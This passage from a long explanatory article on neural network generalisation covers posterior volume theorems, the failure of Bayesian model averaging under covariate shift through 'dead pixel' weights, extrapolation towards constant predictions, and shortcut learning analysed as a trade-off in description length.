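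Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this reasoning into a theorem about ReLU networks with ordinary continuous weights. Take a network of width W and depth D, with every weight between −M and M. Draw the weights uniformly from all settings whose outputs on the n training examples are within a small tolerance τ of the right answers. Assume that some smaller network, of width w and depth d, computes the true function to within τ/2 on every input that can occur. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the drawn network is off by more than τ on a new input is at most

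(C × wWD × log q + log(1/δ)) / n.

Here C is proportional to the numbers of inputs and outputs, and log q grows in proportion to d + 2 but only logarithmically with M and 1/τ. If we leave out C and the logarithms, the number of examples needed is about wdWD. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, that is 300,000, whereas the large network has around ten million weights.

The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. In each layer, w units carry out the small network's computation, and the other units get negative biases large enough to make their outputs zero. Weights leaving those other units have no effect, so they can take any value between −M and M. Most weights in a wide network can vary in this way, and only about wW per layer have to stay within narrow intervals. The embedded copies therefore fill a volume that does not shrink as the number of training examples,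 n, grows. A setting of the weights that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so with enough data the copies fill far more volume than the settings that fit the examples but generalise badly.

The theorem also covers wrong labels. If m of the n labels are wrong, the bound becomes roughly W(wD + m)d/n. With 1 per cent of labels wrong and a width of 1,000, the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. The constant C also makes the bound very loose for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Madhow and Wang do not claim that anyone could train this way. Their result shows that generalisation does not require a clever optimiser, given enough clean data and a small network that computes the right answer. This is compatible with Peleg and Hein's experiments, because 16 images are far too few for the theorem to give a useful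 bound.

The architecture and the optimiser therefore both contribute to generalisation. When there are only a few training images, most of the accuracy above chance can come from the optimiser. But networks drawn from an approximate posterior do about as well as SGD-trained ones when the training set has 10,000 images of digits.

### Agreement on familiar data

All these experiments and theorems concern new examples from the training distribution. Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 test digits, even if they disagree on every sketch or photograph. They could not make the comparison much finer, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of networks they would have to train. The volume measurements are even coarser because they record only the share of test images that a network gets right.

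The argument that more data rule out bad functions also fails under shift, because training data cannot rule out a function whose errors all lie outside the training distribution. In the red-pixel example, x and x XOR y fit the training data equally well, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds, and the rates at which SGD finds them could differ from those odds by any amount. Evidence that the optimiser matters less as data accumulate therefore gives no reason to expect the same on shifted inputs.

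Two procedures can produce networks that generalise equally well but differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled from high-entropy states with networks trained by AdamW, another common optimiser. Both kinds had learned modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, and had similar test accuracy. After further training made them memorise new, noisy data, the high-entropy networks still solved about 95 per cent of the original test problems, and the AdamW networks about 75 per cent. This experiment tests how well a network withstands changes to its parameters, not how well it handles a shift in the test problems.

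*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* points out that how well a network generalises depends on the test data as well as the training set. Each test distribution therefore has its own volume hypothesis, and some of these may be false. Chiang and colleagues raise this possibility for adversarial examples in their slides. They compare two decision boundaries, one of which fills over 10,000 times more volume than the other, and suggest that the architecture may favour boundaries that are easy to attack. The Wang-Landau method could test such cases directly, because Q can also be the accuracy on shifted images.

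## What Bayesian predictions do away from the training data

A network drawn from the posterior is one of many that fit the training data, and a full Bayesian prediction uses all of them at once. For a new input x and training data D, the Bayesian model average is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

where w is a setting of all the parameters, p(y | x, w) is the probability that the network with those parameters gives to the answer y, and p(w | D) is the posterior. In practice, researchers draw a number of networks from the posterior and average their outputs. Ordinary training returns something close to the MAP solution, the single w that maximises log p(D | w) + log p(w). With the usual Gaussian prior, the second term is a penalty on squared weights.

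### Why averaging was expected to help

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that averaging should matter most for models like deep networks, because so many different solutions fit the training data. These solutions agree on familiar inputs, which makes their average confident, but they should disagree on unfamiliar ones, which should make it uncertain.

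In the red-pixel example, suppose the posterior gives equal weight to x and x XOR y. When the pixel turns yellow, the average prediction is 50 per cent "cat" and 50 per cent "dog", which fairly reflects the training data. If the prior instead favours x by nine to one, the average is 90 per cent confident in the answer that x gives. The uncertainty of the average on new kinds of input therefore depends on the prior.

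The least computationally demanding way to approximate the average is a deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Wilson and Izmailov treat ensembles as an approximation to the Bayesian model average, although many researchers had regarded them as a rival to Bayesian methods. Their reason is that the members usually end up in different basins of the loss landscape, while many standard Bayesian approximations describe only one basin. On a small one-dimensional problem, they computed the average almost exactly. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to it than a single-basin approximation, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, they improved on plain ensembles by also sampling around each member. These results seemed to imply that a more exact average would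 do even better under shift.

### What exact sampling found

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the parameters as the position of a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior and records its position after each long slide. Given enough time, the samples follow the exact posterior. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step used the whole training set. The full run needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

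On ordinary test images, the average of these samples was more accurate than a single trained network or an ensemble of 50. On corrupted images it was the worst of the methods compared, and under heavy corruption it did worse than even a single network trained with SGD.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues examined the failure more closely in a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). The Bayesian ResNet-20, the same 20-layer design, beat the MAP solution by more than 5 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but scored 44 per cent to MAP's 69 on the most heavily pixelated ones. They also trained small convolutional networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers, where the Bayesian versions scored nearly 20 points lower than MAP.

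How much accuracy the Bayesian networks lost depended on the kind of shift. When the researchers rotated, stretched or moved the digits, the Bayesian networks remained competitive. When they added artificial fog, the accuracy of one Bayesian network fell to chance level, while that of an ensemble stayed above 90 per cent. On a second photograph collection, the Bayesian version of a CIFAR-10 network was more accurate than MAP but less accurate than the ensemble.

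### Dead pixels

The pixels in the corners of MNIST images are always black, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues call them dead pixels. Each first-layer unit in a fully connected network multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a function such as ReLU to the sum.

1. A black pixel has brightness zero, so its weight is always multiplied by zero during training. Changing the weight changes no prediction on the training data.
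2. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood does not depend on this weight, so if the prior treats the weights as independent, the weight's posterior is the same as its prior.
3. Each network sampled from the posterior therefore has a random value for this weight. The MAP solution has the value where the prior is highest, which is zero for a Gaussian centred on zero.
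4. If noise lights up the corner in a new image, the MAP network still multiplies it by zero. The sampled network multiplies it by a random number and passes the result on.

Suppose the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.4, and 100 dead pixels change to half brightness. The sum in each first-layer unit then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.4 × √100 = 2, which can easily outweigh the digit's contribution.

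In models that are linear in their parameters, these disturbances cancel in the average because positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the average prediction is the same as the MAP prediction. With ReLU units, they may not cancel. For example, if a unit's sum is −1, its output is 0. If half the sampled networks add 2 to the sum and half subtract 2, the outputs are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5.

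Exact Bayesian inference generalises less well than MAP optimisation in this setting because of the prior, not Bayes' rule. An independent Gaussian prior on the weights treats a corner pixel as just as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit, and nothing in the training data contradicts it. MAP uses the same prior but keeps only its peak, at zero, which happens to match the sensible assumption that a pixel that never varied is irrelevant.

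The advantage depends on the weight penalty, because without the penalty the dead weights keep their random starting values, as in Melamed and colleagues' analysis of unused directions.

### Any constant combination of inputs

Dead pixels are rare in photographs, but the argument also applies to any weighted sum of inputs that is constant throughout the training set. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in training. Their contribution to a first-layer unit is

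w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂).

The last term is always zero in training, so the data determine only w₁ + w₂. The difference w₁ − w₂ stays random in the sampled networks and is zero in the MAP solution. If noise makes the two pixels differ, the difference between them affects the outputs of the sampled networks but not the output of the MAP solution.

This explains the pattern across corruptions. Noise breaks the relations between neighbouring pixels, whereas moving or rotating a digit mostly preserves them. Convolutional networks apply the same weights across the whole image, so a single dead corner does no harm, but a relation that holds in every small patch causes the same problem.

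Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along chosen directions in pixel space. The noise badly hurt the Bayesian network's performance but hardly affected MAP's when it was added along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most.

Moving a single trained network through its solution space has a similar effect. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes walks that start from a trained recurrent network and change its parameters while keeping accuracy on the usual inputs at or above 0.99. The networks at the ends of the walks responded differently when the input pulses became weaker, stronger or rarer than in training. For example, strong pulses harmed only the network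 from the undirected walk.

### Repairing the prior

If the prior causes the fault, a better prior should remove it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues gave the first-layer weights the prior N(0, αΣ + εI), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance σ², the weights have variance ασ² + ε. Where the inputs don't vary, the weights are therefore close to zero even when drawn at random from the prior.

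With this prior, the Bayesian networks were competitive with deep ensembles in most tests, and the gains were largest on noise and on images from new sources. But a convolutional network on MNIST improved little until the researchers added another constraint, and on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast the Bayesian network still performed worse than MAP. Two simpler remedies, a heavier-tailed prior and a sharpened posterior that concentrates on the best-fitting networks, did not solve the problem.

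The repaired prior encodes the assumption that input features that did not vary in training are irrelevant to the prediction. This is true of the corner pixels in images of digits. But if the training data came from spring, when every mango was hard, a network with this prior will ignore softness and confidently classify rotten mangoes as good in August.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, point out that in the standard formula a strange input does not change the posterior over parameters. They instead use a prior that depends on the new input as well as the training inputs. For a yes-or-no question, the new input multiplies the prior weight of each parameter setting by p(yes) × p(no). A setting that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 gets a factor of 0.25, about 25 times as much as one that gives it 0.99. The prior therefore favours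 settings that are uncertain about the new input, though strong evidence in the training data can outweigh this preference.

The method was the most accurate in all six image-classification comparisons with other methods that account for distance from the data. However, the tests were small, and a tenth of each training set came from the kind of data that dominated the test set.

### Did the sampler cover the posterior?

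Lucius Bushnaq, in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, doubts that the HMC runs properly sampled the posterior. Bushnaq reasons that if networks generalise because the prior favours simple functions, SGD should at best match exact Bayesian updating. If the sampled networks do worse than SGD-trained ones, poor sampling is therefore the more likely explanation.

The objection rests on a diagnostic called R̂, which compares the variation across several independent sampling runs with the variation within each run. A value near 1 means the runs agree. About 91 per cent of the values for the CIFAR-10 predictions were below 1.1. Most values for the weights were also low, but some were very large. Bushnaq argues that convergence should be judged on the weights, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. The runs could be moving quickly between basins instead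 of spending more time in the large ones, which would give too much influence to small basins that generalise badly.

Agreement between the runs' predictions does not prove that the sampling is correct, since all the runs could share the same bias. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves a network's function unchanged, so two runs can explore equivalent regions in different parts of weight space. The weights can therefore have large R̂ values even when the sampling has not failed.

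Three other points suggest that the objection does not explain the failure under shift. First, the Bayesian networks did better than SGD on ordinary test data, although Bushnaq describes them as generalising worse overall. This is hard to explain if the sampler favoured bad basins. Second, the dead-pixel result is a theorem about the exact posterior, so even a perfect sampler would reproduce those random weights. Third, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues recovered most of the lost robustness with the same sampler by changing only the first-layer prior.

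No method can beat Bayesian updating on average over problems drawn from the prior. Real images do not come from a prior under which corner pixels matter as much as central ones, so this guarantee does not apply when a model with such a prior is used on them.

It is still unclear how much of the 25-point gap on pixelated images comes from this mechanism and how much from imperfect sampling. Guess and check could help settle this because it samples the posterior exactly. One could run it and HMC on the same small network with a few training images, then compare both with MAP on corrupted images. If the two samplers agreed and both were less accurate than MAP, Bushnaq's explanation would fail for that case. Larger networks would need longer runs or an independent estimate of volume.

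### Ensembles and large pretrained models

Deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging, but they avoid the dead-pixel problem because each member is roughly a MAP solution. Their success under shift is therefore poor evidence for exact Bayesian averaging. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested many approximate Bayesian methods on the real-world shifts in WILDS. Combining several single-basin approximations usually improved accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. But ensembles failed when fine-tuning large language models, where methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain were far more accurate. A plausible reason is that the ensemble members all start from the same pretrained parameters and so differ too little.

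Computing requirements are another obstacle. According to Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, an ensemble of three fine-tuned models takes about three times the training time, memory and inference computation of a single model. LoRA freezes a pretrained model and trains small additional matrices, and their method learns a probability distribution over those matrices. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on elementary science questions and tested it on university and professional questions. In the table, the shifted figures are averages over four subjects: computer science, engineering, law and health. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

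| Method | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (MAP) | 77.7% | 42.2% | 9.8 | 35.5 |
| Ensemble of checkpoints from one run | 78.2% | 41.4% | 4.7 | 30.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 77.7% | 43.3% | 7.2 | 18.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 78.1% | 42.7% | 3.5 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6% | 43.1% | 5.7 | 15.2 |

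The Bayesian methods hardly change accuracy on the shifted questions but roughly halve the calibration error. Temperature scaling, a non-Bayesian method that only divides the model's outputs by one number to make it less confident, does almost as well. It cannot change which answer the model ranks first, so its accuracy should match that of ordinary fine-tuning, but its reported accuracy on engineering questions is 3.2 points higher. Accuracy differences of that size therefore probably reflect variation between runs. Even with the best method, the model's confidence on shifted questions is off by about 15 points on average, and the model remains much less reliable than that confidence suggests.

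Some recent models learn to produce the Bayesian average directly instead of by sampling. Prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN, which work on tables of data, train on millions of synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior. Given a set of labelled rows, they then predict the labels of new rows in a single pass. In each synthetic dataset, the labelled and unlabelled rows come from the same source, so the prior contains no shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models can fail without warning when the new rows come from a different source. A version of TabPFN trained on synthetic data with drift did 1.4 points worse on average across 14 shifted datasets, probably because the synthetic shifts differed from the real ones.

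### Far from all the data

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that when an input resembles nothing in the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards the single answer that would minimise average training loss if given for every input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training data. For a network that predicts a number with squared-error loss, it is the average of the training answers.

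In experiments with image and text models trained on eight datasets, predictions were closer to the constant when the test set was more unusual. A test set counted as more unusual if a simple classifier could more easily tell it from the training data.

The cause seems to lie in the later layers. After training, each layer responds strongly only to the few directions in which signals from familiar inputs lie. The signal from a strange input falls largely outside these directions and shrinks from layer to layer, until the biases, the constants that each layer adds, determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues found that the output from the biases alone was close to the best constant answer. The drift thus resembles MAP's resistance to dead pixels, since in both cases training has suppressed the response to directions absent from the training data.

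Predictions may not move towards the constant if an input far from the training data still activates features the network relies on. Adversarial images of digits produced stronger signals than ordinary digits and moved predictions away from the constant. When a network estimated age from faces, blurring the images moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

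*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks that predict a number. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction bounded. In tests on one-dimensional curves, ordinary ReLU networks continued the last trend in a straight line, while the normalised ones levelled off. The guarantee covers only the size of the output, and the bound can be very loose because it grows with the number of training examples.

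*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reconciles the two accounts. Runaway predictions occur where nothing limits the output, while normalisation and high-dimensional inputs favour the constant prediction. Although a classifier's probabilities stay between 0 and 1, it still approaches complete certainty if the scores behind them keep growing.

Whether the constant is a safe default depends on its value and what the user does with it. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a model gets 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. If a network is trained to predict the reward of each action, its predictions move towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining as inputs become less like the training data, so it abstains more often. An ordinary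 classifier's predictions move towards 10 per cent for each class, but it still names one. The two models got similar rewards on familiar images, and the reward predictor's advantage grew with the shift.

When ten classes are equally common, a classifier's default is to give them equal probabilities, which is easy to recognise as uncertainty. The default is harder to recognise when one class is much more common than the rest. If 1 per cent of the scans in a training set show a tumour, the best constant prediction is a 99 per cent probability of no tumour, and a network that drifts towards it on images from an unfamiliar scanner will clear almost every patient. *Exactness at Inference* argues that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than a runaway prediction because it arouses less suspicion.

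## When the simplest fitting function relies on the wrong feature

A network can also fail on images that contain nothing unfamiliar. If the ducks in the training photographs usually appear on water, the network may learn to recognise water and then misclassify a duck in a forest. In this failure, called shortcut learning, the network relies on a spurious feature because it is easier to learn than the intended one. A preference for simple functions encourages shortcut learning whenever the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule.

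### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a widely used test of this kind. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

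A pretrained 50-layer network fitted every training image and scored 97.3 per cent on new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds. It scored 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When training stopped after one pass through the data, that figure was 6.7 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that the network learned the background first. A small part of the shortfall may come from wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that three of the species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds.

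### Slabs and stacked images

Simplicity is hard to measure in natural features such as lakes and ducks. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) therefore designed data in which it can be measured exactly. They count the fewest linear pieces needed in a decision boundary that classifies as accurately as possible using one feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, with one class on each side. In a five-slab feature, the classes alternate across five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

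One of their datasets has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they replaced the values of some coordinates in each test example with values drawn from other examples. This destroys the relation to the label but keeps the overall distribution of values. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all the slab coordinates at once did not change their predictions. The networks were still able to learn the slabs, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the linear coordinate.

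The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car for one class, and a 1 on a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained to do so.

The networks relied on the simpler feature even when doing so lowered their in-distribution accuracy. In another dataset, the linear coordinate carried no information in 10 per cent of the examples, so a network using it alone could reach at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each seven-slab coordinate still predicted the label perfectly. Networks of six sizes scored 94 to 95 per cent, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers randomised the linear coordinate. Neither adversarial training nor ensembling independently trained networks led to any use of the complex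 features.

These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold more widely. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that matter in any dataset: predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, and availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. The slab experiments show that availability can outweigh predictivity, but they don't measure how much extra availability offsets a given loss of predictivity.

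### A price in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an exchange rate. Imagine sending the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. You could describe a rule that predicts labels from images, and then send whatever information the rule leaves out. A more elaborate rule takes longer to describe but leaves less to send. The total cost in bits is

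L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the length of the description of the rule p, and p(y | x) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. A label to which the rule gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label it predicts with near certainty costs almost nothing. Some of this cost is unavoidable if the labels are partly random. Leaving that part out and averaging over possible datasets, the cheapest rule is the one with the lowest

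L(p) + N × D(p),

where D(p) is the average number of excess bits per example, compared with the best possible predictions. If L(p) is the negative logarithm of a rule's prior probability, the cheapest rule is also the one with the highest posterior probability, so the account extends the simplicity prior to rules that fit the data unequally well. (Singular learning theory has a similar trade-off, with volume in parameter space in place of description length.)

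We can compare three rules for the birds using invented numbers. A rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.30 excess bits per example. A rule based on the animal's shape takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.05 per example, because some birds are half hidden by reeds. A third rule also uses every cue to where a photograph was taken, such as the camera's colour cast, and guesses the half-hidden birds from what is common at each site. It takes 5,000 bits to describe and leaves no excess bits.

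| Training examples | Background rule | Shape rule | All environmental cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,050 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **1,500** | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 6,000 | **5,000** |

The learner switches from one rule to a more complex one when N reaches the difference in their description lengths divided by the difference in their excess bits per example. It uses the background rule up to (1,000 − 100)/(0.30 − 0.05) = 3,600 examples, the shape rule from there to (5,000 − 1,000)/0.05 = 80,000, and the environmental cues beyond that. Only the shape rule works at a new site, so more data improves robustness at the first switch and reduces it at the second. In-distribution performance improves at both switches, so a held-out test from the training source would not reveal the loss of robustness.

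There may be no range of training-set sizes in which the learner prefers the robust rule. If the shape rule took more than about 4,180 bits to describe, the learner would switch directly from the background to the environmental cues. And if every waterbird in training were on water and every landbird on land, the background rule would need no extra bits to account for errors. It would then have the shortest total description however many examples arrived, just as more photographs with a red pixel never distinguish x from x XOR y.

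### Measuring the length of a rule

Testing the account requires L(p) for the rules that networks learn. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a network, so Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) with prequential coding.

1. The sender and the receiver have the same images, the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Only the sender has the labels.
2. The sender transmits the first label using the untrained network's predictions. With two classes, this costs about one bit.
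3. Both sides train the network on the labels sent so far, which gives them identical networks, and use its predictions to encode the next label. As the predictions improve, the labels get cheaper.
4. After the last label, the receiver can train the final network without further information. The bits sent have therefore paid for the labels and the network together.
5. Subtracting what the labels would have cost with the final network's predictions leaves an estimate of L(p).

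Suppose the first 500 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 1,000 take 0.4, and all later ones take 0.05. Subtracting the final rate of 0.05 from each label's bits gives the network's description length, 500 × 0.95 + 1,000 × 0.35 = 825 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so the researchers retrained only at exponentially growing dataset sizes.

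### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the account on a version of Colored MNIST. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is 5 or more. Each image came from one of two environments with opposite relations between colour and label. Some images had a watermark, a pattern in the last column of pixels that revealed the environment.

Separate experiments tested the two ends of the window. For the lower end, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right label 75 per cent of the time, while the digit's shape always gave it. For the upper end, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. Flipping 15 per cent of the labels also limited the shape rule to 85 per cent accuracy. The colour still followed the flipped label, so a network could predict every label from the colour if it recognised the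 environment from the watermark, which required memorising 100 watermark patterns.

The researchers estimated the complexity of each rule by training networks on data in which only the relevant feature was informative. They then trained new networks on the full data at many dataset sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which mattered most. The networks switched from colour to shape in one set-up, and from shape to watermark in the other, at about the predicted dataset sizes. Making colour less reliable caused the first switch to happen with less data, and adding watermark patterns caused the second to happen with more. Across all configurations, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal.

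This is strong evidence for the trade-off in this setting, but the prediction is not fully independent of the result, because prequential coding measures a feature's complexity by how fast the same kind of network learns it. The experiment therefore shows that learning curves for separate features predict which one a network will rely on when more than one is available, but not that a complexity measure defined without reference to networks would predict this too.

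The setting is also narrow. The images were semi-synthetic, the networks had only two hidden layers, and the theory considers only rules that use separate features. Real features overlap, and a network can use several at once. Even in these experiments, the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, while the theory predicts that they drop the old feature at a single point.

The arithmetic does help explain the puzzling result on the unreliable linear coordinate. That coordinate leaves one bit unexplained in 10 per cent of examples, or an average of 0.1 bits per example. If a network needs n examples to learn the slabs alone, their description length is at most roughly n bits, because each label takes about one bit to encode until the network has learned the slabs. Switching from the linear coordinate to the slabs could therefore require as many as 10n examples. A training set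 large enough to learn the slabs by themselves may still be too small for their use to shorten the total description. Training on more data would test this.

### Training time and architecture

The formula accounts for the number of examples but not for how training proceeds. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer ReLU network whose correct answer is the XOR of two inputs, while a third input agrees with the answer in all but a small fraction λ of examples. They proved that SGD learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the majority of examples confidently, those examples produce little gradient, and learning slows down while the XOR is still suppressed. If λ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on the exceptions tends to zero, even with data that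 would be enough to learn the XOR if the shortcut were absent. With a fixed λ, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the XOR but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units.

The same slowdown can also help. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that when the examples that fit the shortcut stop producing gradient, the exceptions contribute a larger share of the remaining gradient, which can lead a capable model to move beyond the shortcut. The outcome presumably depends on the number of exceptions and the length of training.

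More data can make a complex feature harder to learn within a fixed training budget. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks to decide whether the number of ones among a hidden half of the input bits is odd. A transformer trained for 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples did better than one twice as wide, trained for 20,000 steps on 240,000 examples. On large datasets, accuracy was low on the training examples too, so the cause was slow optimisation. The effect weakened but persisted when training time grew in proportion to the data. Simple fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, but the transformers were about 35 times larger and had different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Still, Paren's results suggest that the switches Marty and colleagues observed in small, fully trained networks could come much later in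 a transformer with limited training time.

### Making the shortcut cost more

According to the compression account, adding exceptions to the shortcut should make the model switch to the robust rule after fewer training examples. If the background predicts the wrong label for 5 per cent of birds, it leaves about 0.29 bits per example unexplained, close to the figure in the invented example. If it does so for 20 per cent, it leaves about 0.72 bits, and the switch comes at about 1,340 examples instead of 3,600. More varied training environments can supply such exceptions.

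One can also give more weight to the exceptions already in the data. Sagawa and colleagues did this with group DRO, which trains the network to reduce the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. They also penalised large weights 10,000 times more strongly than usual, so that the network could no longer simply memorise the 56 waterbirds on land. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 84.6 per cent. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 21.3 per cent, less than without it. This fits the account, since penalising complexity favours a simple shortcut unless something else raises the loss from using it.

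Group DRO requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance and label every training image for it, though the labels can be approximate. In a task where hair colour is correlated with gender, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 with the exact labels and 37.8 with ordinary training. But protection against one shift may not extend to another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the methods it compared lost accuracy, one of them by about 34.7 per cent.

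The infrared images of prostate tissue are a harder case because their simple cue is partly valid. Oh and colleagues found that the more informative an infrared band was on its own, the less a network trained on it used fine spatial detail. Adding noise to the bands to simulate new environments, and then applying IRM, raised accuracy on new patients from 76.4 to 79.2 per cent. Giving more weight to examples that a first network got wrong raised it to 80.4. These gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, and both results are below the 83.9 per cent for stained tissue. Suppressing the simple cue also removes real diagnostic information. Translating the infrared images into imitation stained ones worked better, giving an accuracy of 83.2 per cent, or 84.7 when the network received both versions.

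### Does pretraining make the robust rule cheaper?

Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains much of what a complex rule needs, so the rule takes fewer extra bits to describe. If pretraining cut the gap between the shape and background rules from 900 bits to 90, the switch would come at 360 examples. They did not test this suggestion, and most of the evidence from other work is unfavourable. For example, the Waterbirds network was already pretrained.

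Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, added a colour tint to ImageNet images. Pretrained networks had almost no effective robustness when the tint was correlated with the label in training but not in the test. They had considerably more when the test used upside-down images or tints absent from training. A theorem for logistic regression suggests why. The trained model keeps its starting weights only in directions in which the training inputs do not vary, as with dead pixels in a network trained without a weight penalty. Pretraining can therefore change how a model treats new kinds of input, but not how much it relies on features that the training data already cover.

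The theorem doesn't rule out Marty and colleagues' suggestion, because it concerns logistic regression, which has no choice between simple and complex rules. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also cite work on language in which pretrained models generalised better from a few examples that contradicted a spurious correlation. But pretraining can make the shortcut simpler too, and the model would switch rules earlier only if the gap in complexity between them narrowed.

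Pretraining is more useful when the fine-tuning data contain no shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women and edited a copy of each to change the hair from blond to another colour or the reverse. A pretrained network fine-tuned on these 64 images was more robust at judging hair colour than one fine-tuned on the full set of more than 160,000 training images. Only the hair colour differs within each pair, so a rule based on anything else predicts the labels no better than chance, and encoding them takes a full bit per example.

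### Training models to use different features

Another approach is to train many models to differ from one another, so that at least some use features other than the simplest. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, added a penalty that grows when two models' outputs respond to the same changes in the input. They tested it on collages of four images, each of which predicted the label. All 32 ordinary models, trained from different random seeds, relied on the handwritten digit and were at chance on the other three parts. Among 96 models trained with the penalty, the best for each part scored 84.7 per cent on house numbers, 71.7 on clothing and 61.7 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks trained on collages in which only that part predicted the label scored 89.7, 77.4 and 68.7.

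The gains on ordinary photographs were small. The best model improved from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent at recognising activities in unfamiliar places, and from 82.9 to 84.2 per cent on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers picked the best models by their scores on the shifted test data, so the figures show what a perfect choice among the models would achieve.

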